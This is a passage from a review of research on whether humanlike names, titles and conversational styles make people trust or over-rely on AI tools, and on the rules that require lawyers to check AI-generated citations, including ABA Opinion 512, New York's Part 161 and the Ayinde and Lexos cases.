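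Some readers did not realise that the plainly described products used AI. The man who trusted an email tool "more than any AI" had read that "automatic pattern matching" powered it; the humanlike version had "artificial intelligence" instead. He rejected MonAI Maker because its name and description suggested AI.

The comparison therefore mixed two changes, since some descriptions became both less human and less recognisable as AI. Being less recognisable as AI would make the plain version more attractive to people who distrust AI, which could hide a benefit from human terms in the humanlike version. Humanlike wording could also make a product less recognisable as AI. The second humanlike description of MindHealth, a dementia test, called it a "digital conversation partner" and never mentioned AI. One participant chose that version and commented, "I prefer this to AI".

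### From choosing a product to relying on it

The experiment measured people's first impressions of short advertisements. Participants never saw any output, so they could not accept an error or check a source. Inie and colleagues label their second question "general trust/reliance", but it measures what people expect of a product, not whether they act on its answers. They did not specifically recruit lawyers or record people's professions, so the responses of any lawyers who took part cannot be separated from the rest.

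The humanlike and plain versions differed less than they could have. Both versions kept the names "Judy", which is a person's name, and "JurisDecide", which suggests that the software makes decisions. Inie and colleagues removed only the kind of human term they were testing, so the plain version of HaulIT, a driverless truck, still "never gets tired or distracted". If readers of both versions already saw the product as somewhat human, the experiment would underestimate the effect of human terms. The humanlike versions also packed an unusual number of these terms into a few sentences. Some readers may have found this contrived, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the terms.

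Bender and Inie, two of the four researchers, published their warning about over-reliance in 2026, after this experiment. The warning is compatible with their data, but it needs support from other experiments.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no direct replication, but several later experiments test parts of the question. When Hou and colleagues analysed recommendation systems alone, the Bayes factors supported no effect of humanlike wording on ten of 13 opinions about AI and were inconclusive on the other three. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading the articles. Those who read humanlike articles about language models did not start using more human terms than the others, and a Bayes factor of about 18 favoured no difference. These results make a general effect of wording less likely. They do not contradict the preference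 for humanlike recommendation apps, because Hou and colleagues asked about AI in society, not about a product that someone might use.

A single label may be too weak to change how people judge a product. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) defined trustworthy AI for participants as AI that does the right thing for ethical reasons. According to Hou and colleagues, such trust-related wording did not change judgements of the product overall.

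A more forceful message can change beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed Americans a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In two experiments, with 470 and 604 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. The second experiment also measured how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The clearest effect came from the machine video, which made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. But that video also explained how the models generate text, and learning this may have made its viewers more careful.

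Descriptions can also change behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), giving people a short description of an AI's values before they wrote with its help reduced their reliance on it by an average of 20.1%, though the description concerned the AI's values rather than how human it seemed.

The follow-up closest to a test of over-reliance comes from human resources and finance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the registration of a trial planned for January 2026, describes professionals reviewing documents with planted errors after reading that the assistant is an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers at organisations that already list AI agents on their organisation charts monitored work from an AI team member called "Alex-3" 16% less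 than work from an unnamed AI tool. There was little sign of an effect among other managers.

This is the best evidence so far that a job title can reduce checking. But it comes from a subgroup, and "Alex-3" had a name as well as a role, so either could have caused the effect. Managers were also most careful when they thought a person had done the work, so seeming human cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps managers see an "AI employee" as responsible for its own work, like a person, but less likely to make mistakes.

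### An experiment that would settle the question for lawyers

A decisive experiment would give practising lawyers a research memo to correct before filing, with access to the sources, a realistic deadline and a bonus for accuracy. Everyone would read the same sentence stating that AI software wrote the memo, so nobody could mistake the plain version for something else. They would also get the same facts about what the software searches and how often it is wrong. Researchers would vary the name and the job title separately, which was not possible with Judy or Alex-3.

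| | Product code | Person's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Described as software** | LR-4, our legal research software | Judy, our legal research software |
| **Described as a colleague** | LR-4, our AI associate | Judy, our AI associate |

A fifth group could read that a junior lawyer wrote the memo, to show how carefully lawyers check a person's work.

The memo might make 16 statements, each with a citation. Twelve would be right, and the other four would rest on an invented case, an altered quotation, a real case that does not support the point, and a decision that a higher court has overruled. The memo could also leave out one controlling case, an omission that researchers should score separately.

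*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the researchers should count rejected correct statements as well as accepted errors. In that experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. How the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Giving an AI tool a job title might likewise lead lawyers to accept more of its statements, whether or not they are correct.

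The researchers should also record which sources each lawyer opens, and ask about doubts at the end. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. The record of opened sources could show whether the title "associate" makes lawyers open fewer cases, even when the errors in the memo are easy to spot without opening any.

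Planting several errors reduces the number of lawyers needed. By the earlier estimate, detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40% to 50% takes about 385 people in each group if each person sees one error. Four errors per person do not count as four people, because someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. The gain is

*independent decisions per person = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *r* is the correlation between one person's decisions. With four errors and a correlation of 0.3, each lawyer counts as about 2.1 people, so 183 on each side of a comparison would be enough. Half the lawyers in the four main groups see the job title and half see the person's name, so the same 366 lawyers can test both. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about 1,450.

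Laypeople could review the same memo in a parallel experiment of the same size. Detecting a ten-point difference between lawyers and laypeople in the effect of the job title would take about twice as many of each. Before collecting data, the researchers should name one main comparison, such as the effect of the job title on accepted errors among lawyers. Otherwise, a study with two professions, two kinds of framing and five kinds of error would produce chance findings as easily as the age tables did.

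A single session would still miss any effect that builds up over time. To test for one, the researchers could have some of the lawyers use the tool in weekly training exercises for two months, with its name and title on every page. The tool would give accurate answers until the last exercise, where the researchers would plant the errors.

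## Humanlike cues in other experiments and the part played by expertise

People may read a product description only once, but they encounter a chatbot's name, face and way of talking every time they use it. These features could affect trust or reliance even though the wording of Inie and colleagues' short advertisements made almost no difference. Experiments suggest that a humanlike manner can make people like a tool more and forgive its failures. The effect of this manner on trust is inconsistent, and its effect on whether people follow advice looks small, though few researchers have measured the latter.

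### Labels and longer descriptions

Studies of automated decisions have called similar software an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "AI". In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of term affected how complex laypeople thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Two studies could therefore disagree merely because they used different words. This work predates ChatGPT, and "AI" may suggest something different to readers now.

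Longer texts do not necessarily have more effect. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italians a "human-centred" text about AI, a technical one, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated six imaginary AI tools for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.20). The tool's purpose mattered far more. Participants trusted the insurance tools most and the relationship tools least.

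This experiment is a weaker test of humanlike framing than the labels suggest, because the human-centred text told the history of AI and did not present any tool as a person. Participants also found the technical text harder to understand, which may have hidden a benefit from its content. They were slightly more willing to follow a tool's advice after reading the technical text (4.51 out of 7) than after reading the human-centred one (4.25), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

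In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw a video presenting language models as companions rated the models' ability to think higher than other participants did (5.00 out of 7, against 4.47). Yet they trusted the models' output less (4.31) than people who saw a video presenting them as tools (4.77). Trust among those who saw the machine video or no video fell in between. The critics assume that people who credit a tool with understanding will trust it more, but that did not happen here. People may consider a companion clever and still prefer a tool for accurate facts.

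### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, built humanlike cues into a chatbot that gives investment advice, where a bad recommendation could cost the user money. The 1,256 participants, most of them American, asked it how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot, which made eight versions. Its name was either "David" or a bot number, its picture was either a photo of a person or an image of a computer, and its conversation was either friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural.

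Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Feature | Humanlike version | Machine-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

A human name made no difference by itself, which suggests that calling a legal product Harvey or Vincent does little to make it seem human. The adviser scored 0.57 points higher when its name, photo and conversation were all humanlike than when all three were machine-like. With a human name and photo but machine-like conversation, it scored no higher than the fully machine-like version.

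Reani and colleagues also measured cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, much like performance trust. Affective trust is a feeling that the adviser is warm and means well, which overlaps with moral trust. The eight versions did not differ significantly on either (p = 0.60 for cognitive and p = 0.28 for affective).

However, people who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more, whichever version they used. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that humanlike features raise trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human. Trust may also make the adviser seem more human, since someone who likes the advice may rate the adviser highly on everything. Random assignment cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers assigned the features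 and not the impressions people formed.

The experiment could have missed a small indirect effect. In its data, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.22 more points of cognitive trust. If that link is causal, the friendly conversation style should have raised cognitive trust by

*0.29 × 0.22 = 0.06 points*

or about 0.07 standard deviations. With about 628 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 and a much lower chance of detecting one this small. But an effect of 0.07 would hardly matter in practice.

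### Whether a humanlike adviser makes advice feel safer

Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. Reani and colleagues report that humanlikeness lowers perceived risk by raising trust, and warn that users may feel safer with an AI that makes serious errors. Their own figures do not support that warning for the average participant. The overall link between humanlikeness and perceived risk has two parts:

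*overall link = direct link + (link to cognitive trust × link from cognitive trust to risk)*

*0.084 = 0.154 + (0.218 × −0.320)*

People who saw the adviser as more human had more cognitive trust in it, and those with more cognitive trust saw less risk. But among people with equal cognitive trust, those who saw the adviser as more human thought the investment riskier. This direct link was stronger than the indirect one through trust, so overall, perceived risk rose slightly with humanlikeness. Reani and colleagues suggest that an emotional tone may sound like a sales pitch, or that a nearly human manner may make people uneasy.

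People who felt more warmth from the adviser (affective trust) saw slightly more risk in its advice once the analysis controlled for cognitive trust, though this result disappeared in another version of the analysis. All these links are weak. Age, gender, education and income explained 2.3% of the variation in perceived risk, and adding humanlikeness raised this to 3.0%.

### Forgiving an AI lawyer that fails

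Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much stronger humanlike cues and found a much larger effect in *Decoding the duality of GAI anthropomorphism and its joint effects*. They recruited people at the entrances of a technology shop and asked them to imagine consulting an "AI lawyer" that looked and talked like a person in one version and was more robotic in the other.

In an experiment with 177 people, participants imagined that an elderly relative had paid $1,000 at a health seminar for a massager worth $100. In the scenario, they went to a community legal assistance centre, where a humanlike or robotic AI lawyer failed to give a useful answer. Participants' average intention to keep using the AI lawyer, rated from 1 to 7, was 4.89 for the humanlike version and 2.88 for the robotic one. The difference corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 1.7, roughly twice the usual threshold for a large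 effect.

An earlier experiment with 284 people varied the AI lawyer's manner and whether it successfully answered a question about a dog bite. The table shows participants' average intention to keep using it. The lower row is derived from the overall averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| | Successful answer | Failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike lawyer** | 5.68 | 5.27 |
| **Robotic lawyer** | 4.14 | 3.35 |

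People were more willing to return to a humanlike generative AI (GAI) lawyer that had failed than to a robotic one that had succeeded. One of the three statements used to measure this willingness was "I'll continue to use GAI lawyer, not calling for anyone's help". Relying on the AI in this way could do real harm to someone who could go to a free legal clinic nearby instead.

The size of the effect probably depends on the strength of the humanlike cues. In the 177-person experiment, the two lawyers differed by 2.9 points in how human they seemed, about five times the largest difference between David and the bot. Participants also felt closer to the humanlike lawyer and trusted its abilities more, which partly explained their willingness to return. But the experiment changed appearance and conversation together, so it cannot separate their effects. Intending to give a tool another chance is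 also different from acting on a wrong answer.

The effect seems to depend on what is at stake. In a final experiment with 319 people, the humanlike manner raised the average intention to keep using the lawyer from 3.92 to 5.25 in a shopping dispute, but made no significant difference in a medical dispute (3.98 and 4.14). Zhang and colleagues argue that people care more about accuracy, and less about warmth, when a problem is important. That is plausible, but participants rated the medical dispute only about half a point more important than the shopping dispute (5.13 against 4.60). They may instead have thought that a medical case needs a human expert.

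### More conversation without more trust

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiments saw prepared answers. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries instead chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a personal name, an informal tone and a varying response speed. It also expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version was neutral and factual.

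People rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale and sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25). But they did not trust it more in a game with real rewards, where each person decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The two versions received almost exactly the same amount (*d* = 0.002). Across all the comparisons between versions, the data were 12 to 35 times as probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

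Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue convincingly that people had no new reason to think the humanlike version would serve them well, because it did not seem any more competent or intelligent. Their results come from harmless small talk, though, and might not apply to someone facing eviction. The average may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike features raised reported trust in Brazil, while one humanlike version lowered it in Japan, but these results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

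Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), found that users prefer more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for humanlike tasks and less for computer-like ones. A client might therefore welcome sympathy from a chatbot while describing a divorce but find the same tone irritating in a list of filing deadlines.

Some humanlike phrases can make people more careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person. A legal tool that writes "I'm not sure this case is still good law" sounds more human than one that states the holding flatly, and is probably safer. Banning the word "I" from legal tools would remove such warnings as well as small talk.

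### Following a robot's random advice

The best evidence on observed reliance comes from a very different task, a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants did not know that its responses were random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

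In the first experiment, 135 people worked with either a life-size robot in the room or a projection of one. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often they followed its advice. In the second experiment, 423 people interacted online with one of three virtual robots.

| Robot | Share of disagreements in which people switched to its answer |
|---|---|
| Human shape, with speech and gestures | 67.9% |
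| Machine shape, with the same speech | 68.9% |
| Machine shape, with a text box | 65.1% |

The two talking robots changed people's answers slightly more often than the one with a text box, a statistically significant difference. Giving a talking robot a human shape had no additional effect. The talking robots also reacted to each choice with remarks such as "I don't agree", and these reactions may have mattered more than the speech itself.

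Participants relied far too much on all three robots. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, even though it had told them at the start that it could be wrong. Removing the human shape and speech would have left almost all of this over-reliance in place. The task was also unusually hard to check because participants could no longer see the image and had to rely on memory, whereas a lawyer can open the cited case.

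### Where the effects stop

The table sorts these results by cue and outcome. A dash means that none of the experiments above gives a result for that combination.

| Cue | Liking or willingness to use | Trust | Perceived risk | Observed reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | No clear effect from general texts about AI | Lower after the companion video than the tool video | – | Lower for self-contradictory answers after the machine video |
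| Name alone | – | No clear effect for the financial adviser | – | – |
| Conversation style, alone or with other cues | Much higher for the AI lawyer after a failure; more messages in live chats | Higher for the AI lawyer; no clear effect for the financial adviser or in the money game | Slightly higher among people who saw the financial adviser as more human | – |
| Voice or body | – | – | – | Slightly higher with responsive speech; no effect of physical presence |

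Humanlike cues often make an AI seem more human without making people trust it more, as happened with the financial adviser and the everyday chatbot. Trust may depend on whether the cues also make the AI seem more capable. Zhang and colleagues' AI lawyer gained trust and also seemed more capable. In the drone task, people who thought the robot intelligent switched to its answers more often, but the human-shaped robot did not seem more intelligent than the others.

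*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that humanlike output is the most fundamental of the language model features that can contribute to over-reliance. The experiments discussed here support the narrower claim that humanlike features matter mainly if they make a tool seem better at the task.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, and also found mixed effects among the five that concerned humanlike features. One found that humanlike explanations had no effect on trust, and another that a mismatch between voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In a third, describing an adviser as human affected acceptance of its advice only after the analysis controlled for perceived competence. Long-term users of virtual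 assistants reported more trust if they saw the assistant as more human, but this is another correlation.

Abramson and colleagues did not combine the results of the 33 studies they reviewed into an average effect. Of those studies, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, so most of this literature cannot show what people did. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on robots, which found that humanlikeness consistently increased trust. Robots have bodies and often share a room with the user, so that result may be a poor guide to the effect in a research tool in a browser window.

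Researchers already know how to measure whether people accept false answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses, gave participants a search engine alongside it, and measured how much of the misinformation reached their final work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a similar experiment that used problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to see whether disclaimers or highlighting reduced over-reliance. Comparing a humanlike and a plain version of the chatbot in either design would test the critics' claim much more directly than another trust questionnaire.

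### Why expertise might protect lawyers

Lawyers can check a tool's legal advice against the law, so they have less need to judge the tool by how it sounds. They are also personally responsible for what they file, which gives them a strong reason to check.

Reani and colleagues provide some evidence that knowledge weakens the influence of humanlikeness on trust. Participants rated their own knowledge of finance from 1 to 7. Among those with low knowledge (2.29, one standard deviation below the average), each extra point of humanlikeness went with about 0.25 more points of cognitive trust. Among those with high knowledge (5.63), it went with about 0.17 more points, about a third less.

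The pattern for perceived risk was more striking, though less certain.

| Financial knowledge | Link through cognitive trust | Direct link | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.093 | 0.042 | −0.051 |
| High | −0.060 | 0.161 | 0.101 |

Less knowledgeable people seem to have found a more humanlike adviser slightly reassuring, while more knowledgeable people became slightly warier. If tenants and lawyers differ in the same way, a humanlike legal chatbot could reassure tenants but make lawyers warier. However, the evidence that knowledge changes the direct link between humanlikeness and perceived risk is borderline (p = 0.056 in one version of the analysis). The effects are also tiny. Making the adviser fully humanlike raised its humanlikeness score by 0.57 points, which would lower perceived risk by only about 0.03 points for less knowledgeable people and raise it by about 0.06 for more knowledgeable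 people.

Self-rated knowledge is a doubtful measure of expertise because it may partly reflect confidence. People who said they knew more about finance also saw the adviser as more human and trusted it more, which does not suggest expert scepticism. Even real knowledge of finance would not have let them test a recommendation inside the chat, whereas a lawyer with access to a legal database can check a citation.

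The importance of a task may also protect lawyers. If a humanlike manner loses its appeal in serious matters, as in the medical dispute, it should affect lawyers least when they prepare a court filing. It might sway them more during routine work, such as a first summary of a long contract, where missing a clause can still be expensive.

### Why lawyers might not be protected

Knowing how to check an AI tool's answers is of little use to a lawyer who has no time to check them. Holbrook and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to see machines as human unless they make a mental effort not to. They propose that stressful, demanding work could therefore make people more likely to see a machine as human and trust it. This is a hypothesis, and their own task was not especially stressful. If it is right, a humanlike tool would have the most influence in the hours before a deadline,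 when a lawyer is also least likely to open the sources.

People's confidence in their own answers also matters. In the second drone experiment, those who switched to the robot's answer had been 50% confident in their own, on average, compared with 67% for those who kept theirs. A tax specialist who takes on a friend's eviction case may be similarly unsure of the answer, despite knowing how to read a judgment.

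Lawyers are also used to delegating research to juniors, and AI may make delegation more tempting. In Hüholt's first experiment, 800 people had to choose which of two charities would receive a donation, or which would lose one. They could make the decision themselves or delegate it. When they could delegate to an AI, 17% did, compared with 6.75% when they could delegate to another person. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% explained that it would make a better decision. About 4% of those who delegated to a person gave that reason.

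A second experiment found that people felt less responsible after delegating, especially to an AI. This would be a serious problem in a law firm, because lawyers who feel less responsible for a memo may put less effort into checking it. But a donation has no correct answer that participants could look up, and nobody could discipline them for choosing badly. Most participants in the first experiment were students with no experience of supervising anyone.

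Lawyers may also become less careful as they get used to AI colleagues. That would fit the "Alex-3" study, where monitoring dropped mainly among managers who already had AI agents on their organisation charts. But organisations that adopt AI agents early may employ people who trust the agents more.

### The missing evidence on lawyers

None of these experiments on humanlike cues specifically recruited lawyers. The argument that expertise protects lawyers from the cues' influence is based on how Americans online rated their own knowledge of finance and how shoppers responded to imaginary disputes. The evidence against it comes from donation choices, a drone simulation and managers in other fields. Trials of lawyers and law students using AI have measured the quality of their work but did not vary how human the tool seemed.

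Doctors are probably the closest comparison to lawyers, since they too have specialist training and answer for their mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment showed that such training and accountability do not prevent over-reliance, but it did not test whether giving the AI tool a name or a friendly manner would have made over-reliance worse.

To test the effect of expertise, researchers could give housing lawyers and tax lawyers the same flawed memo on eviction, from either a humanlike or a plain tool. Both groups would have the same professional duties and could use the same sources. Comparing lawyers with laypeople would not isolate expertise, because those groups also differ in liability, workload and access to databases. If the humanlike version misled only the tax lawyers, knowledge of the subject probably protected the housing lawyers. If it misled both groups equally, firms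 could not assume that specialists will resist the influence of humanlike cues.

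## What lawyers must check and who answers for errors

The duty to check a legal document before filing it is much older than AI. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its citations, whether they came from a chatbot, a paralegal or a colleague. Calling the chatbot an "associate" does not change that. It is less clear how much checking the duty requires, how well checking works, and who else should be held responsible when it fails.

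### Competence, supervision and candour

American states base their rules for lawyers on model rules written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers. Competence means the knowledge and skill that a client's matter reasonably requires. Williams cites an official comment on New York's version that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Supervision means that a firm's managers must set up measures to keep everyone's work within the rules, and that lawyers who direct others must make reasonable efforts to keep those people's work within them. Candour means that a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court, and must correct one they have made.

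A lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has a competence problem, and a partner who lets trainees use chatbots without instruction or review has a supervision problem. If a lawyer finds a fake citation after filing, keeping quiet about it is a candour problem, even if the original mistake was innocent.

Court rules also impose a duty on anyone who signs a filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Many state courts have a similar rule.

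### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but judges cite it when they discipline lawyers. It advises lawyers to gain a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do. They need not become experts, and may rely on other people's expertise. They should also verify the output, and how much checking it needs depends on the tool and the task.

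The ABA accepts that lawyers may sometimes check less. Its example is a tool that summarises a large set of long contracts. A lawyer who has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts, and found them accurate, would not necessarily have to read every remaining contract.

Such a test is more reassuring when it covers more summaries. If the lawyer compares 20 summaries with their contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, by the rule of thumb for zero counts used earlier. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 comparisons without an error, which may mean reading most of the contracts.

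The test results also apply only to the kind of work tested. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The tool's earlier success is weak evidence that it will do the new task well, but the lawyer may not notice that the task has changed.

### New York's Part 161

New York has turned similar advice into a court rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Under its statewide policy, courts should neither forbid lawyers and parties to use AI in preparing court papers nor require them to disclose that they did, because people who file papers have the same duties with or without AI.

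Individual judges may also adopt the model rule attached to Part 161. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper should understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. They must review the paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signer certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. A court may penalise a signer whose certification is wrong. The rule does not cover evidence, because evidence raises separate problems such as faked images.

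The certificate covers only fabricated or fictitious content. It does not cover real cases that don't support the argument or controlling cases that the tool missed. In the Colombian test described earlier, citations to real law that didn't support the claim outnumbered invented ones by about 28 to one. A lawyer could honestly sign the certificate after confirming only that every case exists, without checking for the error that was far more common in that test. New York's older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments still apply to the rest of the brief, but the model rule draws less attention to these other errors than to fabrication.

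Judges and court staff in New York follow a separate policy. According to Williams, the court system's advisory committee believes that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. When the court system's technology division approves a tool, it confirms only that the software is technically safe to use. Someone who sees the tool on the approved list could easily assume that it also suits a particular legal task, which the approval does not establish.

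### The Ayinde judgment in England and Wales

The leading English authority is the High Court's judgment of June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor had filed documents citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied, without checking, on research the client had done using AI.

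The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it applies to those who rely on a trainee's work or an internet search. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must also take practical steps to make sure people comply.

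English courts can order lawyers to pay wasted costs, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer them to the police. In *Ayinde*, the judges decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and there were doubts about her supervision. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

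Later English proposals, like New York's approach, rely on the lawyer's signature for legal argument and treat evidence separately. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, provisionally proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in documents such as written arguments, provided a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content.

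A British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers may also face liability for using AI too little, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The ABA had already suggested in Opinion 512 that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. They would still have to check the results.

### Why a humanlike description is no excuse

The rules above govern what lawyers do, not how they feel about a tool. Williams observes that the documents imposing these duties contain no mention of trust. A lawyer who opens every cited case has complied even if she believes everything a chatbot produces, and distrusting the chatbot does not excuse filing its work unread.

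A lawyer's sincere belief may count for little when a brief contains false authority. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs containing fabricated or misrepresented authority. Sandeep Seth, who drafted most of the worse brief, had asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and provide authority against the other side's motion. He said that he was new to the tool and had not appreciated the risk of invented cases. The court accepted that he did not intend to deceive anyone, but still found a violation because the test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done. It also treated his use of a tool he did not understand as an aggravating factor.

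A lawyer could not excuse unchecked reliance on a product by arguing that it was sold as an "AI associate" and so could be relied on like a human one. The Kansas court told lawyers who had relied on a human colleague that the duty to inquire is nondelegable, meaning that a signer cannot pass it to anyone else. Unchecked reliance would therefore break the rule even if the software were a person.

Honest belief can still affect the penalty. As the court noted, judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, must find bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative if the lawyer can no longer withdraw the filing. A lawyer there who honestly believed a misleading product description might therefore avoid those sanctions, but could still face professional discipline or a client's negligence claim.

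### Where the comparison with an assistant helps

Lawyers have long delegated work to people who are not lawyers, and regulators have used this as a model for AI. The ABA's Model Rule 5.3 covers paralegals, investigators and outside services. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which makes it easier to apply to software. In Opinion 24-1 (January 2024), the Florida Bar acknowledged that its own rule defines an assistant as a person, but advised lawyers to apply many of the same standards to generative AI.

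Comparing an AI tool to a paralegal gives firms a practical starting point, because they already know how to limit an assistant's tasks, protect confidential papers and review work before it leaves the office. A partner would not let a paralegal argue a motion, send out an unreviewed contract or decide whether to settle. The comparison also puts responsibility on the person who delegates.

Comparing an AI tool to a junior lawyer is less useful for deciding how to review its work. A supervisor who knows a junior's work can often learn a lot from a sample. If the supervisor checks three of 12 citations and finds them accurate and well chosen, the other nine probably came from the same careful research. An AI tool can produce 11 excellent citations and one invented one in the same confident style. A lawyer who checks three of those 12 at random has only a 25% chance of finding the invented one.

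People also learn from being caught in an error. A trainee who has had to explain a fake citation to a partner is unlikely to produce another soon afterwards, but a chatbot may make the same error in its next conversation. The vendor may also replace the underlying model without telling the firm.

The biggest difference is that a junior lawyer has duties of their own. In *Lexos*, associate Michael Doell had drafted parts of one brief and lightly edited Seth's work on instructions from senior colleagues. The court thought they had put him in an "untenable position", but still found that he had broken Rule 11 by signing without his own inquiry. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer fired his or her firm's junior attorney after the firm filed a motion with false citations. Because juniors can lose a job or a licence, they have a reason to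 check their work and raise doubts before anyone asks. A firm that replaces a junior with a tool loses this safeguard, even if the tool makes fewer mistakes.

Guidance to treat AI as a junior colleague could also reduce the checking it is meant to encourage. In the "Alex-3" study, managers at organisations already using AI agents monitored a named AI team member less than an unnamed tool, and lawyers might react in the same way.

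When firms choose, test and contract for an AI tool, they should probably compare it to an outside service provider rather than a junior. Firms expect to ask a provider how its service works, test the service and control what data the provider keeps. When lawyers review legal research done with the tool, the *Ayinde* court's other comparison, an internet search, may be safer. Few lawyers would cite a case just because a search result mentioned it.

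### Whether human review is enough

Courts and bar associations generally treat careful human review as sufficient protection against AI errors. This assumes that penalties will make people do the review, and that reviewers can find the errors and have enough time and access to the sources.

*Lexos* is discouraging about whether the review happens. Two of the five signers had not read the briefs. Doell had edited parts of them without checking Seth's research. David Cooper, the local lawyer who filed them, read both in full on the day they were due but checked no citations, because none of them "drew [his] attention". If five signers had each independently caught 80% of errors, the chance that all five would miss a given error would have been

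*0.2⁵ = 0.00032*

or about one in 3,000. The calculation fails if each person assumes that another has checked. Adding signatures then adds people to penalise without adding any protection.

Reviewers can find invented cases and false quotations by opening the sources, but probably not by reading the brief alone, since the false statements may sound more helpful than the real law. The invented material in Seth's brief was unusually specific to his argument, and the court described it as quite strong. Cooper read with some care, having corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but the fabricated citations were in perfect form and had no visible errors for him to notice.

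Lawyers may not check a brief properly even after being warned about specific errors. In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that this version merely removed the quotation marks and kept the false accounts of what the cited cases had decided.

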